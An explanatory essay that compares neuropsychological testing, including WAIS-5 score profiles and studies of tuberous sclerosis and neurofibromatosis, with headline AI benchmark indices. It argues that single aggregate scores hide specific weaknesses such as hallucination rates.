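# Ability profiles or a single score: neuropsychological testing as a model for AI evaluation

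## The proposal and the two kinds of testing it compares

Clinical neuropsychologists study how brain disorders change thinking and behaviour. They test abilities such as attention, memory and language separately because a patient with a good overall score can still have a specific impairment. The case report *Memory Profiles after Unilateral Paramedian Thalamic Stroke Infarction* describes a patient, AB, who had a stroke on one side of the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. AB's IQ was slightly above 100, which is about average and fitted AB's schooling. But AB did worse than average on an alertness test that involved reacting to a cross in the middle of a screen over 80 trials, half of them with a warning tone first. Another patient, SD, had a comparable IQ and normal alertness.

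AI systems get overall scores too. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, combines results from many tests into a single number called the Intelligence Index. Its announcement *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the index and second for accuracy on factual questions, but guessed 59% of the time when it did not know the answer.

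The proposal is that AI evaluators should do as neuropsychologists do and report a profile, a set of separate scores, instead of leading with one number as they now tend to. Each score in a profile covers one ability domain, a group of related mental abilities such as attention or memory. Whether this is good advice depends partly on how the two kinds of testing work, and they differ more than you might expect from their shared vocabulary.

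### How an IQ test produces its scores

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, whose fifth edition (WAIS-5) came out in 2024, is a standard IQ test. An examiner sits with one person and gives them a series of short subtests, each with one kind of task, such as defining words or copying a pattern with coloured blocks. Pearson, the publisher, allows 45 minutes for the seven subtests that yield the overall IQ and 60 minutes for the ten that yield a score in each of five domains.

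A raw subtest score, such as fifteen points for block patterns, means little by itself. The publisher therefore gives the same tasks to a large sample of people, whose results are the norms, and expresses each new result as a position among people of the same age. A subtest result becomes a scaled score, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread; about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) The examiner adds up the scaled scores within a domain and looks up the total in a table to get an index score, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The full-scale IQ is calculated the same way from a longer sum and has the same average and standard deviation. The children's test also works this way. The summary *Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children Fifth Edition* lists the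 same two scales, and OpenStax's *Measures of Intelligence* describes the same progression from subtests to five indices to one IQ.

Pearson's *WAIS-5 Score Report with Demographically Referenced Scores* (2024) has the results of an invented examinee, a woman of 70 with 16 years of education:

| Score | Typical task | Result | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | Explain what words mean | 114 | 82 |
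| Visual spatial | Copy a pattern with blocks | 79 | 8 |
| Fluid reasoning | Find the rule in a set of shapes | 95 | 37 |
| Working memory | Repeat digits in a new order | 82 | 12 |
| Processing speed | Match symbols against the clock | 84 | 14 |
| Full-scale IQ | Seven subtests together | 94 | 34 |

A percentile is the percentage of the reference group that scores at or below a given result. To get from the visual spatial score to its percentile, subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation:

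(79 − 100) / 15 = −1.4

The visual spatial score is 1.4 standard deviations below average. These scores follow a bell curve, and about 8% of people fall below that point, which puts the score at the 8th percentile. The full-scale IQ is 0.4 standard deviations below average, at the 34th percentile. Pearson labels the full-scale score "Average" and the visual spatial score "Very low".

The full-scale IQ is itself an unevenly weighted total. It includes both of the main verbal subtests and both of the main reasoning subtests, but only one subtest each for visual spatial ability, working memory and processing speed. This helps the woman in the example, whose best domain is verbal. Her scaled scores average 8.4 over all ten main subtests and about 9.1 over the seven that make up the IQ.

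These scores are estimates, so Pearson prints a 95% confidence interval with each of them, from 89 to 99 for the IQ and from 73 to 88 for the visual spatial score. It also checks whether the gaps between scores are larger than measurement error would readily explain. The woman's verbal and visual spatial scores differ by 35 points, well above the threshold of about 13, and at most 2% of people at her level of ability have a gap that large. A percentile also depends on the comparison group. Her working memory is at the 12th percentile for her age, but at the 4th when Pearson also takes her education into account.

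### What a neuropsychological battery adds

An IQ test already yields a profile of five domain scores, but neuropsychologists use it as one part of a test battery, a set of tests given together, each aimed at a different ability. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, lists eight main domains: intelligence, attention, learning and memory, language, the perception of objects and space, executive functions, speed of response, and the use of the senses and muscles. Executive functions, such as planning, inhibition and switching between tasks, control goal-directed behaviour.

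Several of these lie largely outside an IQ test. An IQ test measures working memory, for instance, which is what a person can hold in mind for a few seconds, but that gives little indication of whether she will remember a story half an hour later. Pearson publishes a separate Wechsler Memory Scale for that, with norms from the same sample of people so that clinicians can compare the two. Other tests are narrower. *Neuropsychological Evaluations in Adults* gives as examples the Boston Naming Test for verbal functions, in which the patient names pictures, and the Rey Complex Figure Test for visuospatial functions, in which the patient copies an intricate line drawing.

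An examiner also cannot tell from a low score on an IQ subtest why the person did badly, a point the neuropsychologist Sylvie Chokron stresses. In *Testing cognitive functions in children*, she goes through the 14 subtests of a Wechsler test for children aged four to seven and finds that 10 require good visual and spatial processing. In one vocabulary task, the child hears a word and points to the matching picture. A child who cannot make out the pictures will fail, and the examiner may well suspect a language problem. Further tests can separate the two explanations, and some batteries include them. The NEPSY, a battery for children, has core tests in five domains and supplementary tests for following up a low result.

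Even then the inference takes skill because, according to StatPearls, most standard tests draw on more than one domain. The clinician looks for the explanation that fits the whole pattern of scores, and also considers medical records, an interview that may last an hour or two, the patient's behavior, and special tests that detect poor effort or faking. The testing itself can take less than an hour or more than eight.

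Neuropsychologists have long disagreed about whether to use a fixed or a flexible battery of tests. In a fixed battery, such as the well-known Halstead-Reitan Battery, every patient takes the same tests. In a flexible battery, the clinician picks tests to suit the referral question, which is whatever the doctor, school or court that sent the patient wants to know. *Cognitive Complaints and Neuropsychologic Testing* criticizes the many referrals that consist of little more than the words "differential diagnosis". A more specific question, such as whether the illness has affected the patient's judgement, helps the neuropsychologist choose tests.

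Chokron grants that a fixed battery is good for collecting norms and research data, but finds that it often misses what is wrong with a particular child, or has little to do with the complaint that brought the child in. A flexible battery fits the complaint better, but makes it hard to compare patients who have taken different tests. Most clinicians compromise. StatPearls describes flexible batteries as the more common kind, often with a core set of tests and additions as needed. Kalkan and Şişman Bal (2025), in *Nöropsikolojik Değerlendirmenin Metodolojik Çerçevesi*, a Turkish review of the field's methods, likewise find that current practice blends fixed and flexible batteries with older traditions that pay close attention to how a patient goes about a task.

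### Benchmarks and headline scores

The basic tool of AI evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that evaluators use to compare systems. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes several in announcing the fifth version of its index. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In FrontierCode 2.0, an AI system changes real software and is graded on whether a maintainer of that software would accept the changes. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks, which the system carries out by typing commands into a computer.

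A headline score is one number that combines results from many such tests. The usual recipe is to put the results on a common scale, give each benchmark a weight, multiply and add. Suppose that an index has three benchmarks with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. A system that scores 80, 70 and 20 on them gets

0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 65

and so does a system that scores 65 on all three. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the choice reflects a view of what matters; in the Intelligence Index, not guessing wrongly counts for 5% of the total.

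A headline score and its component scores can also rank systems differently. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a headline score from the research organisation Epoch AI. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

As these figures show, evaluators already publish component scores that could form some kind of profile. It would not yet be a clinical one, because the parts of an AI index mostly represent fields of work, such as coding or science, while a Wechsler index score represents an ability used in many kinds of work. The scores also differ in meaning, since an IQ gives a person's position among other people and a benchmark score typically gives the share of tasks a system got right. A score of 57 on an AI index therefore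 doesn't place a system at the 57th percentile.

In clinical terms, a collection of benchmarks is a fixed battery. Every system is given the same tasks, so the systems can be ranked. A hospital that wants to know whether a model will admit when it doesn't know a drug dose has something closer to a referral question, and may not be able to answer it from the model's rank.

### The argument in seven premises

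The case for borrowing the clinical practice has seven premises:

1. A person's overall score can be normal while specific abilities are impaired.
2. The headline scores of AI systems hide gaps of this kind.
3. The abilities of AI systems come apart far enough for the hidden gaps to matter.
4. Evaluators can define separate ability domains for AI systems and measure them.
5. The low points in the resulting profiles are real, and not flukes of the sort that any long series of tests will throw up.
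6. There is a meaningful standard for calling a system's score low, and the tests measure in machines what they measure in people.
7. People who have a profile make better predictions and decisions than people who have only the headline score.

If all seven hold, evaluators have good reason to report profiles. The harm from a failure depends on which one fails. If the abilities of AI systems rose and fell together, a single score would give people most of the information they needed, and a profile would add little. It would be worse if the weaknesses in a profile were flukes, because a developer might spend months trying to fix a problem that never existed. A profile could also be accurate and still not affect anyone's decision about which system to buy or whether to release one.

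Under the premise about standards and meaning, a profile has to meet two requirements, and it could meet one without the other. The first is a comparison group. A visual spatial score of 79 is low because most people of the same age do better, and it is not obvious what the equivalent group would be for a language model. The second is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. Repeating a list of digits tests a person's short-term memory because the digits are gone once the examiner has spoken them, whereas a language model with the digits in its input can copy them.

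Even the claim about people is disputed. Chokron criticizes IQ tests, but she writes that an IQ above what is expected for a child's age will rule out any neuropsychological deficiency. The strongest evidence against her comes from tuberous sclerosis complex (TSC), a genetic disorder that affects the brain and other organs. *International consensus recommendations for the identification and treatment of tuberous sclerosis complex-associated neuropsychiatric disorders* (de Vries, Heunis and colleagues, 2023) lists memory, attention and executive skills among the areas in which people with TSC can have difficulties. A normal IQ does not rule out such difficulties. When researchers gave detailed tests to people with TSC who were of average intelligence, most had a significant cognitive deficit of some kind.

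## Dissociation: a normal IQ with specific deficits in tuberous sclerosis

About one person in 6,000 has TSC. It results from a mutation in one of two genes, TSC1 or TSC2, whose proteins normally work together to limit cell growth. Without that control, benign growths form in the brain, skin, heart, kidneys and other organs. *Long-term cognitive outcomes in tuberous sclerosis complex* (Tye, Mcewen and colleagues, 2019) reports that up to 90% of people with TSC have epilepsy, which typically starts in the first year of life. The effects vary widely, even within a family. *Quality of life and disease burden in tuberous sclerosis* (Sforza, Voci and colleagues, 2026) notes that some people have such mild signs that they never receive a diagnosis.

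IQ varies just as widely. The largest set of figures comes from TOSCA, an international registry of people with TSC that collected data at 170 sites in 31 countries. In *TSC-associated neuropsychiatric disorders (TAND)*, de Vries, Belousova and colleagues (2018) analysed its records on 2,216 people, 885 of whom had a recorded IQ score. Of those 885, 44.4% had a normal IQ, 28.1% had mild intellectual disability, 15.1% moderate, 9.3% severe and 3.1% profound.

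The other 60% of the people in the registry had no IQ score on record. TOSCA collected existing clinical data and did not require any tests, so people may often have been tested because a doctor or teacher was worried. *Tuberous Sclerosis Complex-Associated Neuropsychiatric Disorders (TAND)* (de Vries, Belousova et al., 2020), a later analysis of the final data, compared the people who had IQ scores with those who did not. The two groups were alike in sex, age at diagnosis and type of mutation. That is reassuring, but they could still have differed in ability, and there is no way to check.

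The registry also had a generous definition of normal, which was any IQ above 70. Take someone with an IQ of 75:

(75 − 100) / 15 = −1.67

Only about 5% of people score lower than that, yet this person counts as normal. Sforza and colleagues instead set the cutoff for a normal IQ at 85, and found that 41% of their 66 children with TSC were above it. With a cutoff of 70, the figure would have been 56%. It is fair to say that about half of people with TSC have a normal IQ, but "normal" here can mean anything from exceptional to barely above the threshold for disability.

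### What counts as a dissociation

In a dissociation, one ability is impaired while another is normal. To show one, a neuropsychologist needs two scores from the same person, one below the cut-off for impairment and one in the normal range. The gap between them should also be larger than measurement error would explain. Scores at the 4th and 6th percentiles fall on either side of a 5th-percentile cut-off, but they reflect much the same level of ability.

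*Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* describes three patients with amnesia, SG, MR and AT, who had normal short-term memory and normal scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete visual patterns. An examiner who gave only those tests would have had no reason to suspect amnesia.

A single dissociation can arise simply because one test is harder than the other. If an illness makes a man slightly worse at everything, he may still pass the easy test but fail the hard one, and it will look as though the illness has damaged one ability and spared another. Norms partly correct for this, because healthy people also find the hard test harder. But a hard test can still be better at revealing a small, general weakness.

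In a double dissociation, one patient is impaired in ability A but normal in ability B, and another shows the reverse. Difficulty cannot explain both results, because if the test of A were simply harder, nobody should pass it and fail the test of B. Neuropsychologists therefore regard a double dissociation as much better evidence than a single one that two abilities are at least partly separate.

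A single dissociation, between a normal overall score and an impaired specific one, is enough to support the first premise of the argument for profiles. Double dissociations matter more for deciding which abilities to score separately.

### Three studies of TSC

In 1991, doctors described a group of patients with TSC who had varying numbers of growths in their brains. The doctors judged the patients' intellect to be normal and saw little wrong with their thinking. In 1999, researchers published the results of detailed neuropsychological tests on the same group and a matched comparison group. As mentioned earlier, most of the patients had a deficit despite their average intelligence. Deficits were also significantly more common among them than in the comparison group, and in some patients the pattern resembled one seen in other brain disorders.

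This directly demonstrates the first premise, since the patients had seemed fine both clinically and on a measure of general intelligence. But the deficits differed from patient to patient, so clinicians could not learn from the study which ones to look for.

Ten years later, in *Neuropsychological attention deficits in tuberous sclerosis complex (TSC)*, de Vries, Gardiner and Bolton (2009) gave a set of attention tests to 20 children and adolescents with TSC and to their unaffected siblings. Siblings are a good comparison group because they usually share parents, a home and much of their upbringing. The children with TSC did worse on a range of tests, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, IQ and the fact that some of the children were related.

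Eighteen of the 20 children (90%) had a deficit on at least one test. Seventeen of the 20 (85%) had a deficit on dual tasks, in which a child has to do two things at once, such as looking for a shape on a page while counting sounds. Visual selective attention, the ability to pick out a target among distractions, was a relative strength. A child might therefore search a page well enough and struggle only when doing something else at the same time. A single attention score would average the two abilities and lose the difference between them, as an IQ score does across a wider range of abilities.

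The comparison with siblings adjusts for IQ, but the count of 18 out of 20 does not, so 90% is not necessarily the rate among children with a normal IQ. Some researchers saw the dual-task result as a sign of a vulnerable module in the mind. *Attention deficits in tuberous sclerosis complex (TSC)* rejects this reading as too much like the neuropsychology of adults and argues for a closer look at how the deficit develops. Dual tasks are also demanding, so their difficulty could still explain the result.

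*Executive Function Deficits in Adults with Tuberous Sclerosis Complex*, a 2016 conference paper, is the third study and included only people of normal intelligence. The researchers gave four computerised tests of executive function to 21 adults with TSC and 18 without it. The two groups were similar in age, balance of men and women, and performance IQ, which comes from the non-verbal parts of an IQ test. The researchers compared the groups' average scores and counted how many of the adults with TSC fell below the 5th percentile on each test.

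| Test | Did the group averages differ? | Adults with TSC below the 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial span | Yes | 0% |
| Spatial working memory | Yes, on one error score | 10% |
| Planning | No | 20% |
| Switching attention to a new rule | No | 30% |

The two analyses gave nearly opposite results. The groups differed on the test with no impaired individuals, but not on the two tests with the most impaired individuals.

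Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that 6 out of 20 people score 2 standard deviations below average on a test, and the other 14 score 0.3 above it. The average for the group is

(6 × −2 + 14 × 0.3) / 20 = −0.39

In a study this small, researchers could not distinguish a difference of 0.39 from chance, even though almost a third of the group did very badly. If all 20 people instead scored between 0.5 and 0.9 standard deviations below average, the researchers would probably detect the difference, but nobody would be close to the 5th percentile, which is 1.64 standard deviations below average. So an average across people can hide a deficit, much as an average across abilities can.

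Of the adults with TSC, 52% had a deficit on at least one test. There was no single executive deficit for a drug trial to target, although the researchers had hoped to find one. The deficits appear to have been widely scattered. The percentages in the table correspond to about 2, 4 and 6 people, or 12 low scores in total, and 52% of 21 people is 11, so almost nobody can have had more than one low score. At least three people must have been impaired at planning but not at switching, and at least five at switching but not at planning, which is the pattern of a double dissociation.

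I would not conclude much from this, if only because healthy people sometimes get low scores too, and the researchers counted low scores only in the TSC group.

 

The registry had a larger sample and a lower rate. In its final data, de Vries and colleagues found a deficit in 41.3% of the people who had an IQ above 70 and had taken neuropsychological tests. The rate was probably lower partly because each clinic chose its own tests, and a clinic that gives two tests has fewer chances to find a deficit than a researcher who gives ten. The generous definition of a normal IQ raises the rate, because someone with an IQ of 75 will probably have low scores on many tests without any dissociation.

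Even with these reservations, the results are hard to reconcile with Chokron's view that an IQ above the level expected for a child's age rules out any deficiency. The 2023 consensus recommendations by de Vries and colleagues directly contradict that view, stating that specific deficits are very common in TSC and occur even in people of high to very high intellectual ability. De Vries is also first author on both registry papers and the 2009 study, so the four publications are not independent evidence.

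### A normal IQ can still be a lowered one

TSC probably lowers general ability in many people whose IQ is still in the normal range, which the phrase "normal IQ with a specific deficit" obscures. Tye and colleagues report on the Tuberous Sclerosis 2000 Study, which followed children with TSC for an average of about eight years. At the end, the 38 participants with an IQ of 70 or more averaged 91, while 35 unaffected siblings averaged 110. This 19-point gap is larger than a standard deviation, and it was almost as large for people who no longer had seizures.

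An IQ of 91 is at about the 27th percentile, and no clinician would call it impaired. But the siblings' scores suggest that many of these people would have scored higher without TSC. Among the siblings, IQ rose with the mother's level of education, with a correlation of 0.66. Among the people with TSC, the correlation was 0.02, which is almost no relationship. The disorder seems to have largely overridden the influence of the mother's education, which was strong among siblings in the same families.

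This makes any specific deficit harder to interpret. If TSC lowered every ability by the same amount, more scores would fall below the 5th percentile, and some people would appear to have a selective problem when they had a general one. The adjustment for IQ in the 2009 study and the matched performance IQs in the 2016 study guard against this error, and both studies still found specific difficulties. Most plausibly, TSC often lowers ability in general and lowers some abilities much further.

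IQ also strongly predicts other problems. In the final registry data, 4% of people with an IQ above 70 had autism, compared with 14% of those with an IQ between 50 and 70 and 56% of those below 50. Neuropsychological deficits affected 41.3%, 90.2% and 98.9% of these groups, respectively. A clinician who had only the overall score could therefore be nearly certain of a deficit when IQ was low, but could not rule one out when it was normal.

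Some problems did not follow this pattern. Anxiety disorders were about equally common at every level of IQ, and clinicians recorded depressed mood in 26% of people with an IQ above 70 but only 8% of those below 50. The difference in depressed mood may not be real, since people with an intellectual disability can have trouble describing how they feel.

These deficits are not necessarily severe. By definition, one person in 20 in the reference group scores below the 5th percentile, and a score just below that line counts the same as one far below it. Some people with TSC have extremely low scores. *Event-Related Potentials in ADHD Associated With Tuberous Sclerosis Complex* compares children who have both TSC and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with children who have ADHD alone. The children with TSC had an average IQ of 86. On category fluency, which involves naming as many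 members of a category as possible, they averaged 3.5 standard deviations below the norm, and only about 2 people in 10,000 would score lower than that. But the children with ADHD alone were also well below the norm, by 1.7 standard deviations, and children with both conditions are not typical of people with TSC and a normal IQ.

### How clinicians look for the deficits

At a consensus conference in 1998, experts recommended no evaluation for newly diagnosed adults without apparent difficulties. In 2003, according to the history in de Vries and colleagues' 2023 recommendations, a panel in Cambridge instead called for a comprehensive evaluation of everyone with TSC at diagnosis and at several ages from infancy to young adulthood. The advice was popular, but a decade later fewer than 20% of people with TSC in the UK had received such an evaluation.

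In 2012, another panel introduced the term TAND, for TSC-associated neuropsychiatric disorders, and divided these problems into six levels:

- **Behavioural:** what other people can observe, such as aggression or poor sleep
- **Psychiatric:** diagnoses such as autism, ADHD and depressive disorder
- **Intellectual:** overall ability, as measured by IQ tests
- **Academic:** reading, writing, spelling and mathematics
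- **Neuropsychological:** specific abilities such as attention, memory and planning
- **Psychosocial:** self-esteem, family stress and relationships

IQ and specific abilities are on separate levels, so a clinician who works through all six levels has to assess specific abilities even when a patient's IQ is normal.

The 2012 panel also recommended yearly screening for everyone with TSC. The usual tool is the TAND Checklist, an interview with a parent or, where possible, with the person who has TSC. Most of its questions need only a yes or no, and Sforza and colleagues note that it has no scale for severity. Their interviews identified attention difficulties in 73% of 66 children and problems with executive function in 59%. Families can now also complete a version with numerical ratings themselves, and Chambers and colleagues (2025) found evidence that its scores are reliable and valid.

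In 2023, a group of 24 people, including relatives of people with TSC, recommended an IQ assessment for everyone at diagnosis, yearly screening for specific deficits, and a formal neuropsychological evaluation for people who also have ADHD, autism or a learning disorder. This is less than a full battery for everyone, but it may be more realistic, given how few people received the evaluations that the Cambridge panel wanted.

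The TAND Checklist relies heavily on somebody noticing and reporting a problem. In the 2009 study, which used a different measure, parents' ratings of their children's attention in everyday life failed to identify the children at risk of deficits. De Vries and colleagues concluded at the time that children with TSC should have formal attention tests even if they had a normal IQ, no seizures and no disruptive behaviour.

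*Under-recognized neurocognitive deficits in adults and adolescents with Tuberous Sclerosis Complex* (Keezer, 2025) compares the checklist with brief tests such as the Symbol Digit Modalities Test, in which people match symbols to numbers against the clock. The participants had either no intellectual disability or a mild to moderate one. The researchers concluded that brief tests may help to detect unrecognised deficits, although epilepsy and medication could account for some of them.

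Even when a problem is found, it may go untreated. *Study in Adults With Tuberous Sclerosis Complex Reveals High Burden of Untreated Neuropsychiatric Symptoms* (IR Sant Pau, 2025) reports on 28 adults without severe intellectual disability. About 60% had sleep and attention problems and 80% had mood swings, but only four had ever received psychiatric or psychological care.

Recent studies do not always include the tests that would reveal a dissociation. In *Neurodevelopmental and Behavioral Profiles in Children with Tuberous Sclerosis Complex*, Silva, Bara and colleagues (2026) used IQ tests and measures of behaviour to assess 18 children, and found that all but one met the criteria for a neuropsychiatric diagnosis. They did not test attention or memory separately, so they could have missed a child who struggled only with dual tasks.

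### A different pattern in neurofibromatosis type 1

Some brain disorders do lower the overall score. One is neurofibromatosis type 1 (NF1), another genetic disorder that affects both the body and thinking. In *Neurocognitive functioning in adults with neurofibromatosis type 1*, Doser, Jepsen and colleagues (2024) tested 103 Danish adults with NF1 and 38 without it. The average IQ was 87.5 in the group with NF1 and 98.8 in the group without it.

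The researchers expressed each result in standard deviations from the comparison group's average. The adults with NF1 scored 0.77 below that average for IQ, 0.68 below for sustained attention and 0.94 below for recalling a complex drawing. For multitasking they scored 0.21 below, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had expected a general weakness but found an uneven profile, in which intelligence was more impaired than sustained attention. An IQ test would have detected only part of the problem, because only about 6% of the adults with NF1 had an IQ below 70, and nearly all the others had a normal IQ by TOSCA's definition.

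The multitasking result and the dual-task deficits in TSC are too weak as evidence to show a double dissociation between TSC and NF1. The TSC study tested children and the NF1 study tested adults, on different tasks, and people with TSC tend to have a lowered IQ as well. The NF1 comparison group was also small, because only 13% of the people invited took part.

On questionnaires, the adults with NF1 reported significantly more trouble with working memory and planning in daily life than the comparison group did, although their test scores for both were not significantly worse. This is the reverse of the TSC study, where tests found deficits that parents had missed. Doser and colleagues suggest that doing one structured task at a time in a quiet room may show the best a person can do rather than how they manage on an ordinary day. Of the adults with NF1, 14% had a job, compared with 71% of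 the comparison group, and the researchers think the everyday difficulties may be part of the reason.

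## Aggregation: what a headline AI score keeps and loses

A single score can fail to show a weakness because nobody tested the ability (omission) or because a low result was averaged with higher ones (dilution).

Many of the deficits that IQ tests miss in TSC are in abilities the tests don't measure. Most of the children in the 2009 attention study had a deficit on dual tasks, but no Wechsler subtest requires a child to do two things at once. The Wechsler tests also leave out most of long-term memory. An examiner would learn next to nothing about either ability even from a perfect score.

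For dilution, suppose that someone gets the average scaled score of 10 on six of the seven subtests behind the full-scale IQ and a 4 on the seventh. A 4 is two standard deviations below average, at about the 2nd percentile. The total is

6 × 10 + 4 = 64

The woman in Pearson's sample report had the same total, which gave her an IQ of 94. So a very poor result on one subtest lowers this person's IQ by only about six points.

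Publishing the subtest scores is enough to fix dilution, because readers can then see the score of 4. Fixing omission requires another test.

### Inside the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis publishes how it calculates its Intelligence Index, so readers can check it for both problems. The fifth version, from October 2026, combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories. The weights below come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and the best scores are the ones Artificial Analysis reported at the launch.

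| Category | Benchmark | Task | Weight | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Carry out long business projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1812 |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Run workflows in business software | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes to real software | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
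| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete complex jobs with typed commands | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks | 15% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts without guessing | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

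Two of these scores are not percentages. The AA-Briefcase figure is an Elo rating, a scale from chess based on head-to-head comparisons, and the AA-Omniscience figure is a net score between −100 and 100.

Claude Opus 5.5 led the whole index with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50. The ranking changed a day later, on October 28, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra came second, five points above GPT-6 Astra.

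Dilution can hide strengths as well as weaknesses. When Opus 5.5 led the index, it had the best score on only three of the nine benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scored 46 overall, 12 points behind the leader. Anyone who used the index to choose a model for that kind of work would have passed over the strongest candidate.

Even the overall score can vary for the same model, because many models have an effort setting that controls how much work they put into a task. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its maximum setting and 35 at its lowest, slightly below the much weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort. It also cost a tenth as much to run.

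### A 46-point gap and its effect on the index

AA-Omniscience consists of 3,000 factual questions, which a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines accuracy as the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the percentage of the remaining questions that the model answers incorrectly, rather than partially or not at all.

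The hallucination rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). These are results from version 1.1 of the test, which is the version in the index. (Argon's rate on the previous version was 15%, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports, so it would be a mistake to mix the two.) The index uses 100 minus the hallucination rate, with a weight of 5%. The difference it makes is therefore

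0.05 × (96 − 50) = 2.3

When the models don't have the right answer, Argon makes something up less often than Opus 5.5, by 46 percentage points. That difference gains Argon 2.3 points on Opus 5.5 in the overall score, but Argon was still 8 points behind.

Most of the 2.3 points then disappear, because the same benchmark also contributes accuracy to the index, and Opus 5.5 knows more. Argon's accuracy was 48%. The accuracy of Opus 5.5 follows from its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If its accuracy is *a*, then half of the remaining questions got wrong answers, and

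*a* − 0.5 × (100 − *a*) = 48

which gives an accuracy of about 65%. Accuracy has a weight of 10%, so Opus 5.5 gets back

0.10 × (65 − 48) = 1.7

Argon's total advantage from the benchmark is 0.6 of a point.

Out of every 100 questions, Opus 5.5 answers about 65 correctly and 17 wrongly, while Argon answers 48 correctly and 2 wrongly. A quiz team would want Opus 5.5, but a hospital that worries about invented drug doses might well prefer Argon. The hospital would learn almost nothing useful from the 0.6 of a point. The benchmark's own net scores, 48 for Opus 5.5 and 46 for Argon, would not help much either, so dilution can happen even within a single test.

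Artificial Analysis gives non-hallucination a weight of 5%. If it raised that weight to about 19% and shrank the others in proportion, Argon would catch up with Opus 5.5. It would be hard to show that either figure is right, because the right weight depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who gets it.

A model's hallucination rate can also rise while its index score improves. The rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This lowered the newer model's index score by less than half a point, and the score still rose five points overall.

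The second premise holds here, because guessing is a large weakness that a reader could not infer from the overall score. Guessing is arguably a habit rather than an ability, though, so it is not quite the AI equivalent of a memory deficit.

### What the index leaves out

The Intelligence Index mostly tests models on English text. Artificial Analysis tests speech, images and other languages separately. In HLE-Diamond, which is part of the index, 272 of the 1,000 questions include an image, but those questions account for only about 2.7% of the index's weight.

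Several of the firm's other tests cover abilities that have no test of their own in the index. IFBench tests how well models follow precise instructions. AA-3D has models build interactive 3D scenes, and AA-Robotics tests how well they can understand, plan and act in the physical world. Artificial Analysis (2026), which announces a separate Decision Index, describes AA-Symmetry, a test of whether a model's answers stay the same when a question is reworded. It has 120 questions, with variations such as reordered options and negated yes/no questions. The Decision Index also rewards models for being confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong.

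None of the index's nine benchmarks is designed to test whether a system can learn something new and still know it in a later session. The IQ test has a similar omission, since it doesn't include delayed recall, which measures roughly the same ability in a patient.

A headline score can hide a model's weakness by leaving out the test that reveals it, or understate the weakness by combining that test with others. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the Intelligence Index. It scored 14 points lower on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, which is not part of that index, because it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. Artificial Analysis includes this test in a different headline score, the Coding Agent Index, where the model scored three points lower than its predecessor.

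Artificial Analysis also drops tests as models improve. In September, it removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, as "saturated", meaning the best models did so well that the test no longer separated them (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The physics benchmark in the fifth version started with 70 questions, and the firm cut the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts.

Replacing easy questions with harder ones makes sense if the aim is to rank the leading AI systems. Neuropsychologists, though, have good reason to keep easy tests. Most healthy adults can name common objects in pictures, so it is informative when a patient can't. AI researchers call a system jagged if it is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find easier. An index made up of ever harder questions is poorly suited to finding such weaknesses, because the questions that would reveal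 them are removed first.

### When strengths can offset weaknesses

In a weighted average, a good result anywhere can make up for a bad result anywhere else. There are other ways to combine scores, and many of them belong to a single family called the power mean. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and an exponent *p*, it is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* scores. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Lowering *p* reduces how much a high score can offset a low one.

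Here are three invented systems with scores in ten domains:

| Type of mean | 60 in all ten | 75 in eight, 10 in two | 75 in eight, 0 in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (*p* = 1) | 60 | 62 | 60 |
| Geometric (*p* → 0) | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 60 | 33 | 0 |
| Minimum (*p* → −∞) | 60 | 10 | 0 |

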